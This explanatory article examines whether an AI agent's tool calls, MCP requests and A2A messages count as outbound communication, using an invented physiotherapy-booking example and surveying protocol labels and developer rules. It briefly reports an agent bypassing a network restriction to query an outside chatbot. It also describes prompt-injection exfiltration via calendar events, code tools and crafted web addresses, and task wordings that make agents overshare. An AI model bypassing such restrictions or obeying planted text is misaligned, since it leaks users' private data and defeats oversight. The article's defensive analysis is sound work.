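# Whether an AI agent's messages to other agents and external APIs count as outbound communication

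## How an agent's calls to tools, APIs and other agents work

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions as well as answer questions. The user is the person or organisation the agent acts for. People use agents to look things up, edit files, query databases and book appointments, and agents do nearly all of this by sending requests to other software. Some requests stay on the user's computer, while others send text to a company the user has never heard of or to a second agent that works for somebody else.

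Outbound communication is information that an agent sends to a recipient outside the user's control. An email to a receptionist clearly qualifies, and many users want to read it before the agent sends it. People disagree about whether a search query or a message to a clinic's booking software also counts when it contains the same facts. Following a call from the model that writes it to the outside software that receives it helps show how much the definition covers.

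### An appointment to book

Take an invented case. A user recovering from knee surgery asks an agent to book a physiotherapy session for at most $150. On the way to a booking, the agent might do any of the following:

- (a) look up a bus timetable, to see which clinics the user can reach;
- (b) send a search service a query that names the surgery and the user's postcode;
- (c) discuss possible times with the clinic's own booking agent;
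- (d) call a tool named confirm_booking, which reserves a slot and carries a $60 late-cancellation fee;
- (e) email the clinic's receptionist instead.

By this point the agent's working text may also include the surgeon's discharge letter, the user's calendar and the $150 ceiling, though no single step needs all of them.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a network connection or press a button itself. An ordinary program around the model does those things. This program is known as the host in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools.

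The host gives the model the user's request and a description of each available tool. The model then writes either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request with a tool name and arguments. The host's software carries out any tool call, adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again. The loop stops when the model writes an answer instead of another call, or when the host reaches a time or cost limit. A one-sentence request about physiotherapy could easily set off a dozen rounds, and the user sees none of them unless the host displays them.

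In each round, there is a short interval after the agent has written the full call and before any of it is sent to the tool. A gate, meaning any check that can stop the call from being sent, can run in this interval. A person can do the check by reading the call, or a program can test the call against a rule.

Before an agent calls any tool, the conversation may already have gone to the developer of its model. Many agents use a model that runs on its developer's servers, so the conversation, including the discharge letter, is sent there in every round. The user accepted that recipient by choosing the agent. The three channels below add more recipients.

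### A direct API request

An API is an interface that lets one program send requests to another. For step (a), suppose the agent's developer has written a function that queries the transit authority's API. The model writes a tool call with the function's name and two arguments, a stop and a time. The host runs the function, which builds a web request to the authority's address and usually attaches a key that identifies the account making the request.

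So far the user's side has handled everything, with the model writing the arguments and the developer's code packaging them. The user loses control of the text when the authority's server receives the request. Encryption normally prevents the networks in between from reading it, but the authority must be able to read it to answer. The authority now has a bus stop, a time, a key and a network address, and the user cannot retrieve them. The server returns the timetable as data, and the host adds it to the conversation for the next round.

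The developer fixed the destination in advance, and the function accepts only a stop and a time, so the model had almost no way to mention the knee. Through a channel with a free-text field, it could include such details.

### An MCP tool call

MCP exists largely to spare developers the tedious work of writing a separate function for every service. Anthropic created the protocol, and it has spread widely. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main software kits when it announced the July 2026 version.

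MCP divides the work between a host, its clients and the servers (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture*, 2026). The host runs the agent, controls which connections the agent may use and enforces any consent rules. Each client runs inside the host and connects to exactly one server. The server provides tools and runs them, either as a process on the user's machine or as a service on the internet.

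A call goes through these steps, which Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives in order:

1. The client asks the server for its list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description and a schema, which specifies the arguments the tool accepts.
2. The host shows that list to the model, and the model selects a tool and writes the arguments.
3. The client sends the server a request of the type tools/call.
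4. The server runs the tool and returns a result, which the client passes back to the model.

For step (b) of the booking, the request in the third stage could look like this, leaving out some standard fields about the client:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search",
    "arguments": { "q": "physiotherapist after knee surgery 3056" }
  }
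}
```

The "id" lets the client match the reply to the request. The "name" identifies the tool, and the model writes all the text under "arguments". The client adds the protocol version, its own name and a list of what it supports. The tool's name also appears in a header, so gateways can route or block the call without reading the body.

On the user's side, the model writes the query and the client sends it. If the search server is remote, the query leaves the user's control when that server receives it. Anything the server does next, such as searching its own index, querying a second company or writing a log, happens in its operator's software.

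The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specifies that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation, and the full history stays with the host. In the example, this keeps the discharge letter and the calendar from being sent automatically, but it doesn't restrict what the model writes in the query. The surgery and the postcode reached the search company because the model put them in the "q" field, which accepts any text. MCP's official documentation describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on its own understanding of the situation, although the same page advises that a human should be able to refuse a call.

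A server can also stop partway through a call to request input. It returns a result marked "input_required" with its question, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. At the July release, Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, gave two uses he had in mind, confirming the cost of a new project before creating it and confirming a query that would delete data. The clinic could use the same mechanism for confirm_booking to request approval of the $60 fee, which would protect the user from an unwanted charge. It would not protect the user's information, because the server has to receive the call and its arguments before it can request anything.

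### An exchange with another agent

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers step (c), in which the agent deals with something that can ask questions and make proposals. Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that it moved in August 2026 to the Agentic AI Foundation, which already housed MCP. Version 1.0, released in March 2026, changed many details that older guides describe. Commercial software has been catching up since. For example, MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) record its move from version 0.3.0 to 1.0.0 in August.

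In *Lesson 14*, the engineer Addy Osmani writes that an agent sends a tool a function and its parameters and expects a result, whereas it gives another agent a goal and leaves the method open. A2A handles exchanges between agents with four objects: the agent card, the message, the task and the artifact. Ghumare (2026) explains them in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers.

The agent card is a public file at a fixed address on the clinic's website. It lists what the booking agent does, where to reach it and how to log in. When fetching the card, the user's agent reveals little to the clinic's server beyond the fact that someone requested it.

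The client on the user's side then sends a message with one or more parts, each of which can hold text, a file's raw bytes, a web address or structured data. Here one text part might ask for a first appointment next week, before noon if possible. Sending the message passes that text from the user's side to the clinic's software, or to that of the company that supplies it. Each message also carries a role, and the role names can mislead newcomers. In Google Cloud's *REST Resource* reference for the protocol, the "user" role marks any message from the client to the server, even if no human wrote or saw it.

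The clinic's agent can reply in either of two ways, according to A2A Project's *Life of a Task*. A plain message ends the matter. Otherwise it opens a task, a unit of work with its own identifier and history, which then moves through a set of states:

- submitted and working, while the clinic's agent has the job in hand;
- input required and authorisation required, when it has stopped and needs something from the other side;
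- completed, failed, canceled and rejected, which are final.

There is also a ninth state, "unspecified", for technical reasons. Anything the task produces, such as a proposed appointment, is called an artifact in the protocol.

Much of the negotiation over times happens in the input-required state. The clinic's agent offers Tuesday at 10:15 and asks which knee it is and whether the user has a referral. The user's agent replies with a second message under the same task identifier, and perhaps a third. The user could have inspected the search tool's single field before the agent used it. In an A2A exchange, later messages depend on the other agent's questions, which nobody on the user's side can list in advance, so anyone who approves the first message does so without seeing the later ones.

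The user's agent also learns very little about the agent it is talking to, because A2A treats the remote agent as opaque. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* states that agents can work together "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". Ghumare explains that the user's side gets a card, a task identifier and the states the task passes through. The clinic's agent may well call MCP servers of its own, but A2A does not describe those calls to anyone outside.

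The protocol also doesn't determine whether the recipient is a tool or another agent. Ghumare notes that in practice the same server often does both jobs. The clinic could put its booking agent behind an MCP tool with one free-text argument, and it would look just like the search service to the user's agent.

### Four kinds of recipient

It is more useful to sort calls by who runs the software that receives them.

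| Recipient | Who runs it | Where the text leaves the user's control | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool on the user's own machine | The user | It does not, unless the tool passes it on | Reading the calendar file |
| Tool on a remote server | Usually an outside company | When the server receives the call | Timetable, search, confirm_booking |
| Agent in the same system | The same host as the first agent | It does not, unless that agent makes outside calls | A helper agent that compares prices |
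| Agent run by someone else | The counterparty or its supplier | When the first message arrives | The clinic's booking agent |

The counterparty is the person, organisation or agent on the other side of an exchange, in this case the clinic.

The rows for the user's own machine and the user's own system need some care, because "local" describes only the first hop of a call. A local MCP server typically exchanges text with the client through the computer's standard input and output, as Google Cloud's *MCP server overview* describes, so the call itself doesn't use a network. But the server is often a program that a stranger wrote. The official Model Context Protocol tutorial warns that a local file server runs with the permissions of the user's account and can do anything with files that the user could do by hand. A local server with network access can also forward what it receives.

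The same goes for a helper agent. Suppose the main agent gives it the whole case, including the surgery and budget, and asks for a price comparison. At this point, the facts haven't left the system. If the helper then searches the web, or runs on a different developer's model, they leave one step later. A gate that checks only the main agent will miss this.

Distance is a fair first guide to who controls a server, but a remote server can still belong to the user. A hospital, for example, might run its own MCP server in its own data centre and let its staff's agents query it. Those calls cross a network but reach only the hospital, which is the user here.

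### Two questions people tend to merge

In step (e), the model sends the email by writing a tool call, perhaps to a tool named send_email, with an address, a subject and a body as arguments. The host's software carries out the call, a mail company's server takes the text, and the clinic's mail server receives it. Until the receptionist opens it, an email from an agent is a tool call like the others. Anything that distinguishes it must come from its recipient, contents or effects.

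An agent's call raises two separate questions. The first is classification, or whether the call sends information to a recipient outside the user's control. The second is approval, or whether the call should wait until someone has checked it, as a message to a person might. People rarely need to separate these questions with email, since many users would answer yes to both for a message to a receptionist. They may therefore treat an answer to one as an answer to the other when they think about other calls. Someone who finds it absurd to approve a timetable lookup may conclude that the lookup is not communication, while someone who has noticed that it sends data to an outsider may conclude that it needs approval.

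The timetable request in step (a) is outbound under the definition above because it sends a stop and a time to the transit authority. The disclosure is almost harmless, though, and a user who had to approve every such request would soon stop reading them. Conversely, an agent that deletes the user's only copy of the discharge letter from a local disk communicates with nobody, but most people would still want to be asked first.

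Steps (b) and (d) also pose different risks to the user. The search query in (b) commits the user to nothing, but it links an operation to a postcode on a company's server. The confirm_booking call in (d) might carry only a slot number and a name that the clinic already has, but it exposes the user to a $60 fee. If both calls ought to wait for approval, the reasons differ, and the person approving them would need to check the wording of the query in (b) and the clinic's cancellation terms in (d).

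## How protocols and AI developers define a call that reaches outside

Agent protocol maintainers and model developers have already had to decide which calls need special treatment, because their software needs a rule to apply before each call goes out. They describe these calls with terms such as "external", "open world" and "side effects", which don't all cover the same calls. The knee-surgery search in step (b) is harmless under some of the definitions and a disclosure under others.

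### What MCP advises about confirmation

The current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, dated July 28, 2026, has the widest coverage. It says that a human should be able to refuse a call and recommends that clients show the user a tool's inputs before sending them to the server. This is to avoid "malicious or accidental data exfiltration", meaning data reaching someone who should not have it. The advice to show inputs covers every tool, whether it books appointments or looks up buses, and only makes sense if the arguments of any call might disclose something.

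Both recommendations use the word SHOULD, which in technical standards marks advice that a developer can set aside for a good reason. The same page lets developers offer tools through any interface and doesn't require a particular way of involving the user. An agent can therefore send the knee-surgery query without showing it to anyone and still conform to MCP.

The page is also inconsistent about which operations the user should confirm. Its opening warning recommends confirmation prompts for "operations", while its security advice recommends them for "sensitive operations". A developer who followed the opening warning would ask the user to confirm even a bus timetable lookup, but one who followed the security advice would have to decide which operations are sensitive and might well exclude searches.

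### The four tool annotations

MCP gives developers some help with that decision. A server can attach tool annotations, which are labels that describe how a tool behaves. They date from the March 2025 version of the specification, and apart from a display title there are four of them:

| Annotation | What "true" means | Value if the server leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
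| destructiveHint | The tool may delete or overwrite things, as well as add them | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool may interact with external entities | True |

If the clinic published confirm_booking with no annotations, a client should by default treat it as a tool that can change things, might destroy something, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside. But in a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, the maintainers reported that many servers ship without annotations and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. Even an official example server had annotations on only one of its 18 tools until May 2026, when the project accepted *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*, a change contributed by olaservo (2026).

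Every annotation is also a claim by the server about itself. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, reviewed the original proposal and thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered how they would use a flag they could not trust. Basil Hosmer, who wrote the proposal, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The specification adopted a compromise. Every annotation is a hint that clients must treat as untrusted unless the server is trusted, and each client decides how much weight to give it.

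Even an accurate readOnlyHint label can mislead, because it describes what a tool changes and not what data it receives. A search changes nothing in the search company's index, so the company can truthfully mark its tool as read-only. The maintainers give skipping the confirmation dialog as an example of what a client might do with this label. A client that did so, and checked nothing else, would send "physiotherapist after knee surgery 3056" without the user seeing it.

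### What "open world" and "external" leave unsettled

The openWorldHint annotation is the closest to a label for outbound communication. The Model Context Protocol documentation for Kotlin gives web search as an example of an open world and a memory tool as an example of a closed one. The C# documentation describes an open world as containing an "unpredictable or dynamic set of entities" and a closed domain as well defined.

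This wording sorts tools by how predictable their contacts are, but a predictable contact can still be an outsider. The timetable tool in step (a) contacts a single known authority, so its author could fairly mark it as closed. The clinic could do the same for confirm_booking, which only accesses the clinic's own diary. The memory tool is the most awkward case because it matches the documentation's example of a closed world, yet if it runs on a company's server, any notes the agent saves about the discharge letter are stored on a computer that the user doesn't control.

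In their March post, the maintainers interpret the label differently, with more attention to place. They say openWorldHint describes where a tool reaches and what its output might carry back. They also call it the hint most sensitive to deployment, because "external" could mean anything beyond the local machine or anything outside a corporate network, depending on where the server runs. For example, the hospital described earlier runs its own MCP server, which is internal for a nurse's agent. If the hospital also let an insurer's agents query the server, their queries would go to another organisation. If a tool's author writes one fixed label for both groups, it will be wrong for one of them.

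Some companies settle the doubt by marking all their tools as open-world. Outreach, which sells software for sales teams, says in its *Tool Annotations* that all its MCP tools have openWorldHint set to true because they reach Outreach's own backend. On that reading, almost any tool on a remote server is open-world, including the remote memory tool. This is closer to the definition of outbound communication used here, but the label doesn't help anyone choose between remote tools when it applies to almost all of them.

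The label also uses a single true-or-false value to cover both what the agent sends out and what comes back. The maintainers advise treating anything external as a possible source of untrusted content, and their example of a client using the label is one that scrutinises a tool's output. They are worried about prompt injection, in which text planted in material the agent reads causes it to follow someone else's instructions. A page in the search results could contain such text, which is a good reason to be careful with the results, but that doesn't help the user decide whether the agent should have sent out the surgery and the postcode.

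### OpenAI's definitions, tried on a remote lookup

OpenAI's Apps SDK, a kit for building apps that run inside ChatGPT, uses MCP's annotation names but defines two of them differently. According to OpenAI's *Reference*, a read-only tool may look up or calculate something but must not change any data or "send data outside of ChatGPT". A developer sets openWorldHint to true if the tool "publishes content or reaches outside the current user's account", and ChatGPT then summarises the impact before asking for approval. OpenAI requires both annotations and destructiveHint, which are all optional in MCP.

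The condition about sending data, which MCP's version of readOnlyHint lacks, seems to provide the missing protection for the user's query. If the search service in step (b) became a ChatGPT app, the tool would be read-only under MCP's definition because it would change nothing. Under OpenAI's definition, it depends on what counts as sending, since the query has to leave ChatGPT for the app's server to run the search. Taken literally, OpenAI's wording would rule out the read-only label for any remote tool that accepts an argument, even one that accepts just a bus stop and a time. The label would then be nearly useless for apps, which mostly exist to fetch things from elsewhere.

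OpenAI probably means something looser: "send data" describes a tool whose job is to send something, such as emailing a letter or uploading a file, and doesn't cover the arguments of a lookup. OpenAI's own example, a tool that lists a user's saved recipes and is marked as read-only, is compatible with this reading. But that tool takes no arguments, so the call contains little beyond the tool's name and whatever identifies the user. The example therefore doesn't show how to classify a call that contains a sentence about someone's knee. A second example on the same page, a search tool with a free-text query, would have settled this, but OpenAI's sample code for it has no annotations.

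The looser reading makes the label usable, at the cost of letting the surgery and the postcode leave under the name "read-only".

OpenAI's version of openWorldHint uses the user's account as the boundary, rather than the computer or the company network. The saved recipes are on the recipe company's server, but they belong to the user's account there, so fetching them doesn't reach outside it. Outreach would mark a tool like that as open. The account boundary probably matches what people expect, since few would feel they were communicating with anyone by opening their own recipe list. It works less well for confirm_booking. If the user has an account with the clinic, the reservation arguably stays within it. The tool also doesn't delete or overwrite anything, so a developer could set destructiveHint to false. The only sign of the $60 fee would then be that the tool isn't read-only, which is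 also true of a tool that adds a recipe to a list.

OpenAI states that these hints only affect how ChatGPT frames a call to the user, and that servers must still enforce their own authorisation rules.

### The proposal for a separate egress label

Dumbris (2026), in *MCP Tool Annotations*, criticised openWorldHint for combining two risks, reading untrusted input and sending data out. The article describes a discussion on the specification's repository, number 2382, which began in March 2026 and proposed three new hints:

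- sensitiveHint, for a tool that accesses or returns private data;
- egressHint, for a tool that can transmit data outside the system boundary;
- reversibleHint, for a tool whose effects someone can undo.

Dumbris writes in support of MCPProxy, a product that sits between agents and servers and applies rules based on annotations, so Dumbris has an interest in richer labels. The criticism of openWorldHint still seems right, because a tool that fetches a stranger's web page and a tool that emails a file put the user at risk in different ways.

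But egressHint has the same problem as OpenAI's read-only label. Dumbris's examples of egress are sending email, uploading files and publishing content, which all involve tools built for sending. MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026) defines an egress tool more broadly, as one that can send data externally. The search tool fits that definition because its query field accepts any text. The label would need one definition or the other, and both have real drawbacks. If every remote tool with a text field counts as egress, the label will apply to so many tools that users will learn little from it. If only tools built for sending count, the search tool can send the knee-surgery query without carrying the label.

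MCP has not adopted the egress label. Dumbris expected it in a later version of the specification, but Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists the July version's changes, contains no new tool annotation. Formal changes to MCP begin as Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs). The maintainers' March post listed five SEPs on annotations and related features, none named for egress. An interest group now reviews such proposals. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* (April 2026) lists four on the group's agenda, also with no egress label among the titles, and limits the group to making recommendations.

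One of the four proposals, on trust and sensitivity, comes from staff at GitHub and OpenAI and would serve part of the same purpose in a different way. As Dumbris describes it, the proposal attaches labels to the data that tools return, and a session's sensitivity can rise but never fall. In the physiotherapy example, the session would become sensitive once the agent had read the discharge letter and stay so for every later call. This would flag the search query, but also the timetable request unless the client checked what that request contained.

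The charter also mentions preflight checks, in which a client would get details about a tool before running it, and raises the question of whether annotations should be able to change between calls. A label specific to each call would be more accurate than one fixed label per tool, but it could reduce privacy. If the client had to send the arguments to the server to get that label, the server would have them before anyone had approved sending them.

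The maintainers offer questions for judging any new annotation, including what a client would do differently because of it and whether it helps with combinations of tools. An egress label does well on both, since a client could hold egress calls once a session had touched private data. It does badly on another question, whether the annotation is a hint or a contract, because a dishonest server could leave egressHint set to false. The maintainers advise anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't leak data to use network controls or a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what software can reach.

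### What counts as communicating in the security rules

Security researchers usually begin with what an attacker could do. In June 2025 the software developer Simon Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Language models can't reliably tell their user's instructions from instructions planted in a web page or an email, so an attacker who controls one piece of that content can get an agent with all three capabilities to read private data and send it out.

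In their March post, the maintainers use the trifecta to argue that risk belongs to a whole session rather than to any single tool. They cite a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious event description in Google Calendar, an MCP calendar server and a tool that ran code on the local machine. The maintainers identify the code tool as the critical part. The code it runs can open a network connection, even though the tool is local and few people would call it a communication tool. Under the trifecta, then, a tool communicates externally if data can get out through it, whatever its purpose.

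This definition is wider than OpenAI's definitions because it covers local tools that an account boundary would miss. It is also narrower, because it is meant to prevent theft and so depends on whether an attacker can collect what leaves. The timetable function's call is outbound, but it sends a stop and a time to one fixed address, which gives an attacker almost nothing to use. Step (b) also falls partly outside the trifecta, because no attacker is involved. The model included the surgery to improve the search, but the search company still learns about it.

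Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, builds on the same idea. Under the rule, an agent working without human supervision should have at most two of three properties in a session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it can change state or communicate externally. The third property combines changing state with communicating, so it covers both the confirm_booking call and deleting the only copy of the discharge letter, even though the deletion sends nothing. Combining them makes sense in a rule about when an agent needs supervision, since either can hurt the user, but it doesn't help decide whether a call is communication.

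### What the developers' behaviour documents add

In the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, a tool call is a message that names the tool as its recipient. By this usage, a line of code that the model sends to a Python program on the same system and an email to the clinic are both messages, so the word "message" doesn't distinguish communication from computation.

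OpenAI asks for caution based on an action's consequences. The document tells the model to take extra care with tool calls whose side effects are "difficult or impossible to reverse," and its two examples are sending an email and deleting a file. Only the email is communication, but the user can't undo either action. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* similarly expects a model in agentic settings to fill in missing details on its own while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

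Whether this passage covers the knee-surgery query depends on whether disclosure counts as a side effect. There's a decent argument that it does, because the user can't take back the query any more than they can unsend an email. But a developer who thinks of side effects as bookings, purchases and deletions could read the passage as allowing the search.

The Model Spec is more definite about tool output, which by default has no authority to instruct the model. If the clinic's booking agent replies through a tool and asks for the full discharge letter, the model should treat the request as information and decide whether to send the letter based on the user's instructions. This matters for step (c), where the other agent's questions largely determine what the user's agent says next.

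Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, generally favours good judgment over strict rules and procedures, and leaves subjects such as tool integrations to separate guidelines. Anthropic says clear rules make the most sense when errors are so serious that people need to be able to predict what the model will do, when the model's judgment may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would give people a reason to manipulate the model.

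Sending someone's medical details to a stranger plausibly meets all of these conditions, since the loss is permanent and an attacker can aim a prompt injection at the model's judgment, while the bus timetable meets none of them. Anthropic's reasoning therefore seems to support a firm rule for some outbound calls and discretion for the rest, though that is an inference from its general approach. The constitution also prioritizes human oversight and asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human checks on it, such as an instruction to stop an action. An agent that followed this would respect a gate once someone had set it up.

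### Four tests for the same call

Most of these definitions rest on one of four tests, and some combine two.

- Recipient: who or what gets the call. The programmers' documentation for openWorldHint uses a version of this, since it depends on whether the tool's contacts are a known set. The common intuition about email uses another, in which a message counts because a person reads it.
- Boundary: whether the call crosses a line around the user's machine, network or account. Outreach's labels, OpenAI's openWorldHint and the egress proposal all work this way, with different lines.
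- Content: what the call contains. MCP's advice to show inputs before sending them depends on this, as does the proposal to track how sensitive a session has become.
- Effect: what changes as a result. This is the basis of readOnlyHint in MCP, destructiveHint and the Model Spec's warning about side effects, and the Rule of Two adds it to the boundary test.

Someone can also deliberately impose a boundary on an agent. According to Press Trust of India, OpenAI's September 2026 account of an incident included an agent's query to an outside chatbot. This was an incident because the agent had bypassed a network restriction to send the query, which would otherwise have been an ordinary message.

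The table applies the four tests to the booking. Under the recipient test, a call counts as outbound communication if a person or another agent receives it. Under the boundary test, it counts if it leaves the user's control.

| Call | Recipient | Boundary | Content | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Timetable lookup | No, a program | Yes | Very little: a stop and a time | None |
| (b) Search query | No, a program | Yes | Yes: the surgery and the postcode | None, unless disclosure counts |
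| (c) Discussion with the booking agent | Yes, another agent | Yes | Depends on what it asks and what the user's agent answers | None until the agents settle on a time |
| (d) confirm_booking | No, a program | Yes | Very little: a slot and a name the clinic has | Yes: a reservation and a possible $60 fee |
| (e) Email to the receptionist | Yes, a person | Yes | Depends on the wording | The user can't unsend it, and it may lead to a booking |

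All five calls cross the boundary, so all five are outbound communication as defined here. This definition doesn't help the user choose which calls to check, and the other tests would each select different ones. A user who checks only messages to people and agents will read the email but miss the search and the fee. If they check only effects, they will catch the fee but still let the search company learn about the surgery.

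Only the content test clearly covers the search, and it is also the hardest to apply in advance. A server can declare properties of its tool, such as whether it deletes files or contacts other companies, but it can't declare that a query will mention knee surgery, because the model hasn't written the query yet.

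## What information leaves in a call

A search also sends information out, because the agent has to describe what the user wants before it can find it. A good description often includes the reason the user wants it.

### The search query in full

For step (b), the model wrote one argument:

```json
{ "q": "physiotherapist after knee surgery 3056" }
```

The search company's server receives this text along with the details that the client software adds. Together they support several inferences:

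| What arrives | What the company can infer |
|---|---|
| "physiotherapist" | Someone wants treatment, probably soon |
| "after knee surgery" | Someone has had a knee operation or is about to, and may have trouble getting around |
| "3056" | That person probably lives near this postcode |
| The client's name | An AI agent sent the query on somebody's behalf |
| An account key and a network address | Possibly who that somebody is |

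Whether the company can identify the patient depends mostly on the account key. If the user signed up for the search service personally, the company now has medical information about a named customer. If the agent's developer sends every user's queries through one account and its own servers, the company learns only that one of the developer's users is probably recovering from knee surgery near 3056. That's much better for the user, although later queries could narrow down who they are. The inferences may also be wrong, since the patient could be the user's mother.

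A version with less in it would be:

```json
{ "q": "physiotherapy clinics 3056" }
```

The company now learns that somebody near 3056 wants physiotherapy, which could just as easily be for a stiff neck. The agent still needs a clinic that treats knees, but it can often check this on the user's side by reading the descriptions in the results. It could also search the whole city, then use the postcode to sort the clinics by distance.

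These cuts broaden the search, so it returns more irrelevant clinics for the model to read and might miss a small clinic that the original query would have found. Cutting "physiotherapy" as well would make the search useless, so the smallest useful query here contains a kind of clinic and a rough area.

The agent was working normally when it wrote the longer query. Many people would type the same thing into a search box, and the extra words probably improve the results. But someone who types a query knows what it contains, whereas an agent's user may never see it.

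### Context the model attaches

A search box usually gets a few words, but other tools accept much more. Suppose confirm_booking has an optional "notes" field. The clinic needs only a slot number and a name, but the model might add the date of the operation, the user's medication and a preference for mornings, because each seems helpful.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected ten ways of wording an ordinary task that tend to make agents disclose too much, even though none includes a request for private information. One is to tell the agent to fill in open-ended fields such as notes and background thoroughly. Another is to tell it to quote its sources word for word, including any sensitive details in the quoted passage.

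In one test, a recruiting coordinator asked an agent to email a hiring manager about the candidates, keeping the source's wording wherever it affected a candidate's standing. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, included a background-check note about one candidate's misdemeanour record from 2017. The manager was entitled to know how far each candidate had got in the hiring process, but not to see that note.

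Attachments make it even easier to send more information than the recipient needs. If the clinic's booking agent asks whether the user has a referral, the user's agent could answer "yes" or attach the whole discharge letter. Either would answer the question, but the letter would also give the clinic everything else the surgeon wrote.

### A web address as a message

When an agent opens a web page, it sends the site the page's full address. An address can contain text such as search terms, and websites commonly record the addresses visitors request.

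OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how an attacker can use prompt injection to make a model request a web address that contains private details, such as the title of a document. The attacker then reads those details in the site's logs. The user may not notice, because software can also request addresses in the background when it loads an image or previews a link. A tool that made such requests would still fit MCP's read-only label.

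OpenAI lets an agent open a web address automatically only if that exact address already appears in an index of the public web, compiled by a crawler with no access to users' conversations. An address that the crawler found independently is unlikely to contain the user's data. For any other address, the agent tries a different site or the user gets a warning. Limiting agents to well-known sites would help, but OpenAI considers it insufficient because many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, and strict lists produce so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

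OpenAI also applies this mechanism to searches and page visits in Deep Research, its research agent. If a request would send a third party something the assistant learned in the conversation, the software either shows the user what it would send and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request. OpenAI therefore treats a search in this product as a possible disclosure, though its definition of a read-only app leaves unclear whether a search is one. The knee-surgery query seems to count as one, because the agent learned about the operation from the user. But a check that stopped every query containing something the user had mentioned would stop nearly all useful searches, so the check has to distinguish the details a search needs from those it doesn't.

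The address check is meant only to stop private data from leaving in the address itself. An agent can still disclose something by choosing a public page. If it opens a hospital's page about recovering from a knee replacement, the hospital's server records that someone was interested in the subject. One visit reveals very little, but a series can reveal more.

### What a series of calls reveals

In *MosaicLeaks* (2026), a language model plays an outside observer watching a research agent. The agent answers a question in several steps, taking some facts from private documents and others from the web. The observer sees only the agent's web queries and must use them to answer questions about the private documents, or abstain if the queries don't reveal enough. The agent can leak an answer over two queries, for example when one shows what it is investigating and a later one contains a fact from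 the private documents.

During the booking, the agent's searches could easily reveal more together than they do separately. The agent reads in the discharge letter that the operation was a ligament reconstruction and searches for how soon physiotherapy can start afterwards. It then sends a trimmed query, "physiotherapy clinics 3056", and searches for reviews of one clinic. If all three searches go to the same company under the same key, the company can link the operation, the postcode and the likely clinic. Trimming the second query achieves very little because the first has already revealed the operation, and a gate that examines each call separately might well pass all three. The bus timetable lookup goes to a different organisation, so the search company wouldn't see the user's travel plans unless somebody passed them on.

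Agents can also disclose information without writing any text. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study, SPILLage, which found that web agents overshare through their clicks and navigation. For example, an agent that ticks a "post-surgical rehabilitation" filter on a clinic directory discloses the surgery.

Qiao and colleagues study an agent that combines information on the user's side and then discloses its conclusion. In their main example, a user wants an expense report. The agent finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card showing that the guest recruits for a competitor, and a search about non-compete clauses. Each is fairly innocent alone, but the agent puts them together and writes in a report to the user's manager that the user may be looking for another job.

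They define the risk precisely. Let *I* be the user's request, *o*₁ to *o*ₙ the results that the tools return, and *S* a conclusion about the user that the task doesn't need. A case qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- *S* is sensitive, such as a health condition or a plan to change jobs;
- no single result is enough to support it, so (*I*, {*o*ᵢ}) ⊬ *S* for every *i*;
- some set *M* of two or more results is enough, so (*I*, *M*) ⊢ *S*.

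Here, ⊢ means that the evidence supports *S* with high confidence, according to a model and an audit. This is weaker than a logical proof.

Qiao and colleagues built 1,000 such cases and tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model chose from six tools, received results the researchers had written in advance, and then answered the request. On average, the models completed 98.0% of the tasks and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%. Leakage rose from 78.7% when the conclusion depended on two results to 93.4% when it depended on five. Letting four of the models reason before answering reduced their average leakage from 89.4% to 81.4%.

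These rates don't estimate how often agents leak in normal use, because every case was designed to contain a sensitive conclusion and the model needed the same tool results to finish the task. The researchers scored the final answers. For the four models that reasoned first, they also scored the reasoning text, which disclosed the conclusion in 82.4% of cases on average. They didn't measure outgoing calls, but a model that readily states such a conclusion in a report might also put it in a search query.

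### Contextual integrity

To book an appointment, the agent has to tell the clinic who the patient is and why they need treatment. A list of forbidden facts doesn't work very well, because whether a fact is appropriate to share can depend on who receives it.

Contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, deals with this by judging each flow of information against the norms of the setting it came from. It describes a flow with five parameters:

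| Parameter | The search query in (b) | A message to the clinic in (c) or (e) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject: whom the information is about | The user | The user |
| Sender | The user's agent | The user's agent |
| Recipient | A search company | The clinic, through its booking agent or its receptionist |
| Type of information | A knee operation and a postcode | A knee operation and suitable times |
| Transmission principle: the terms on which it passes | The search company's terms of service | For treatment, in confidence |

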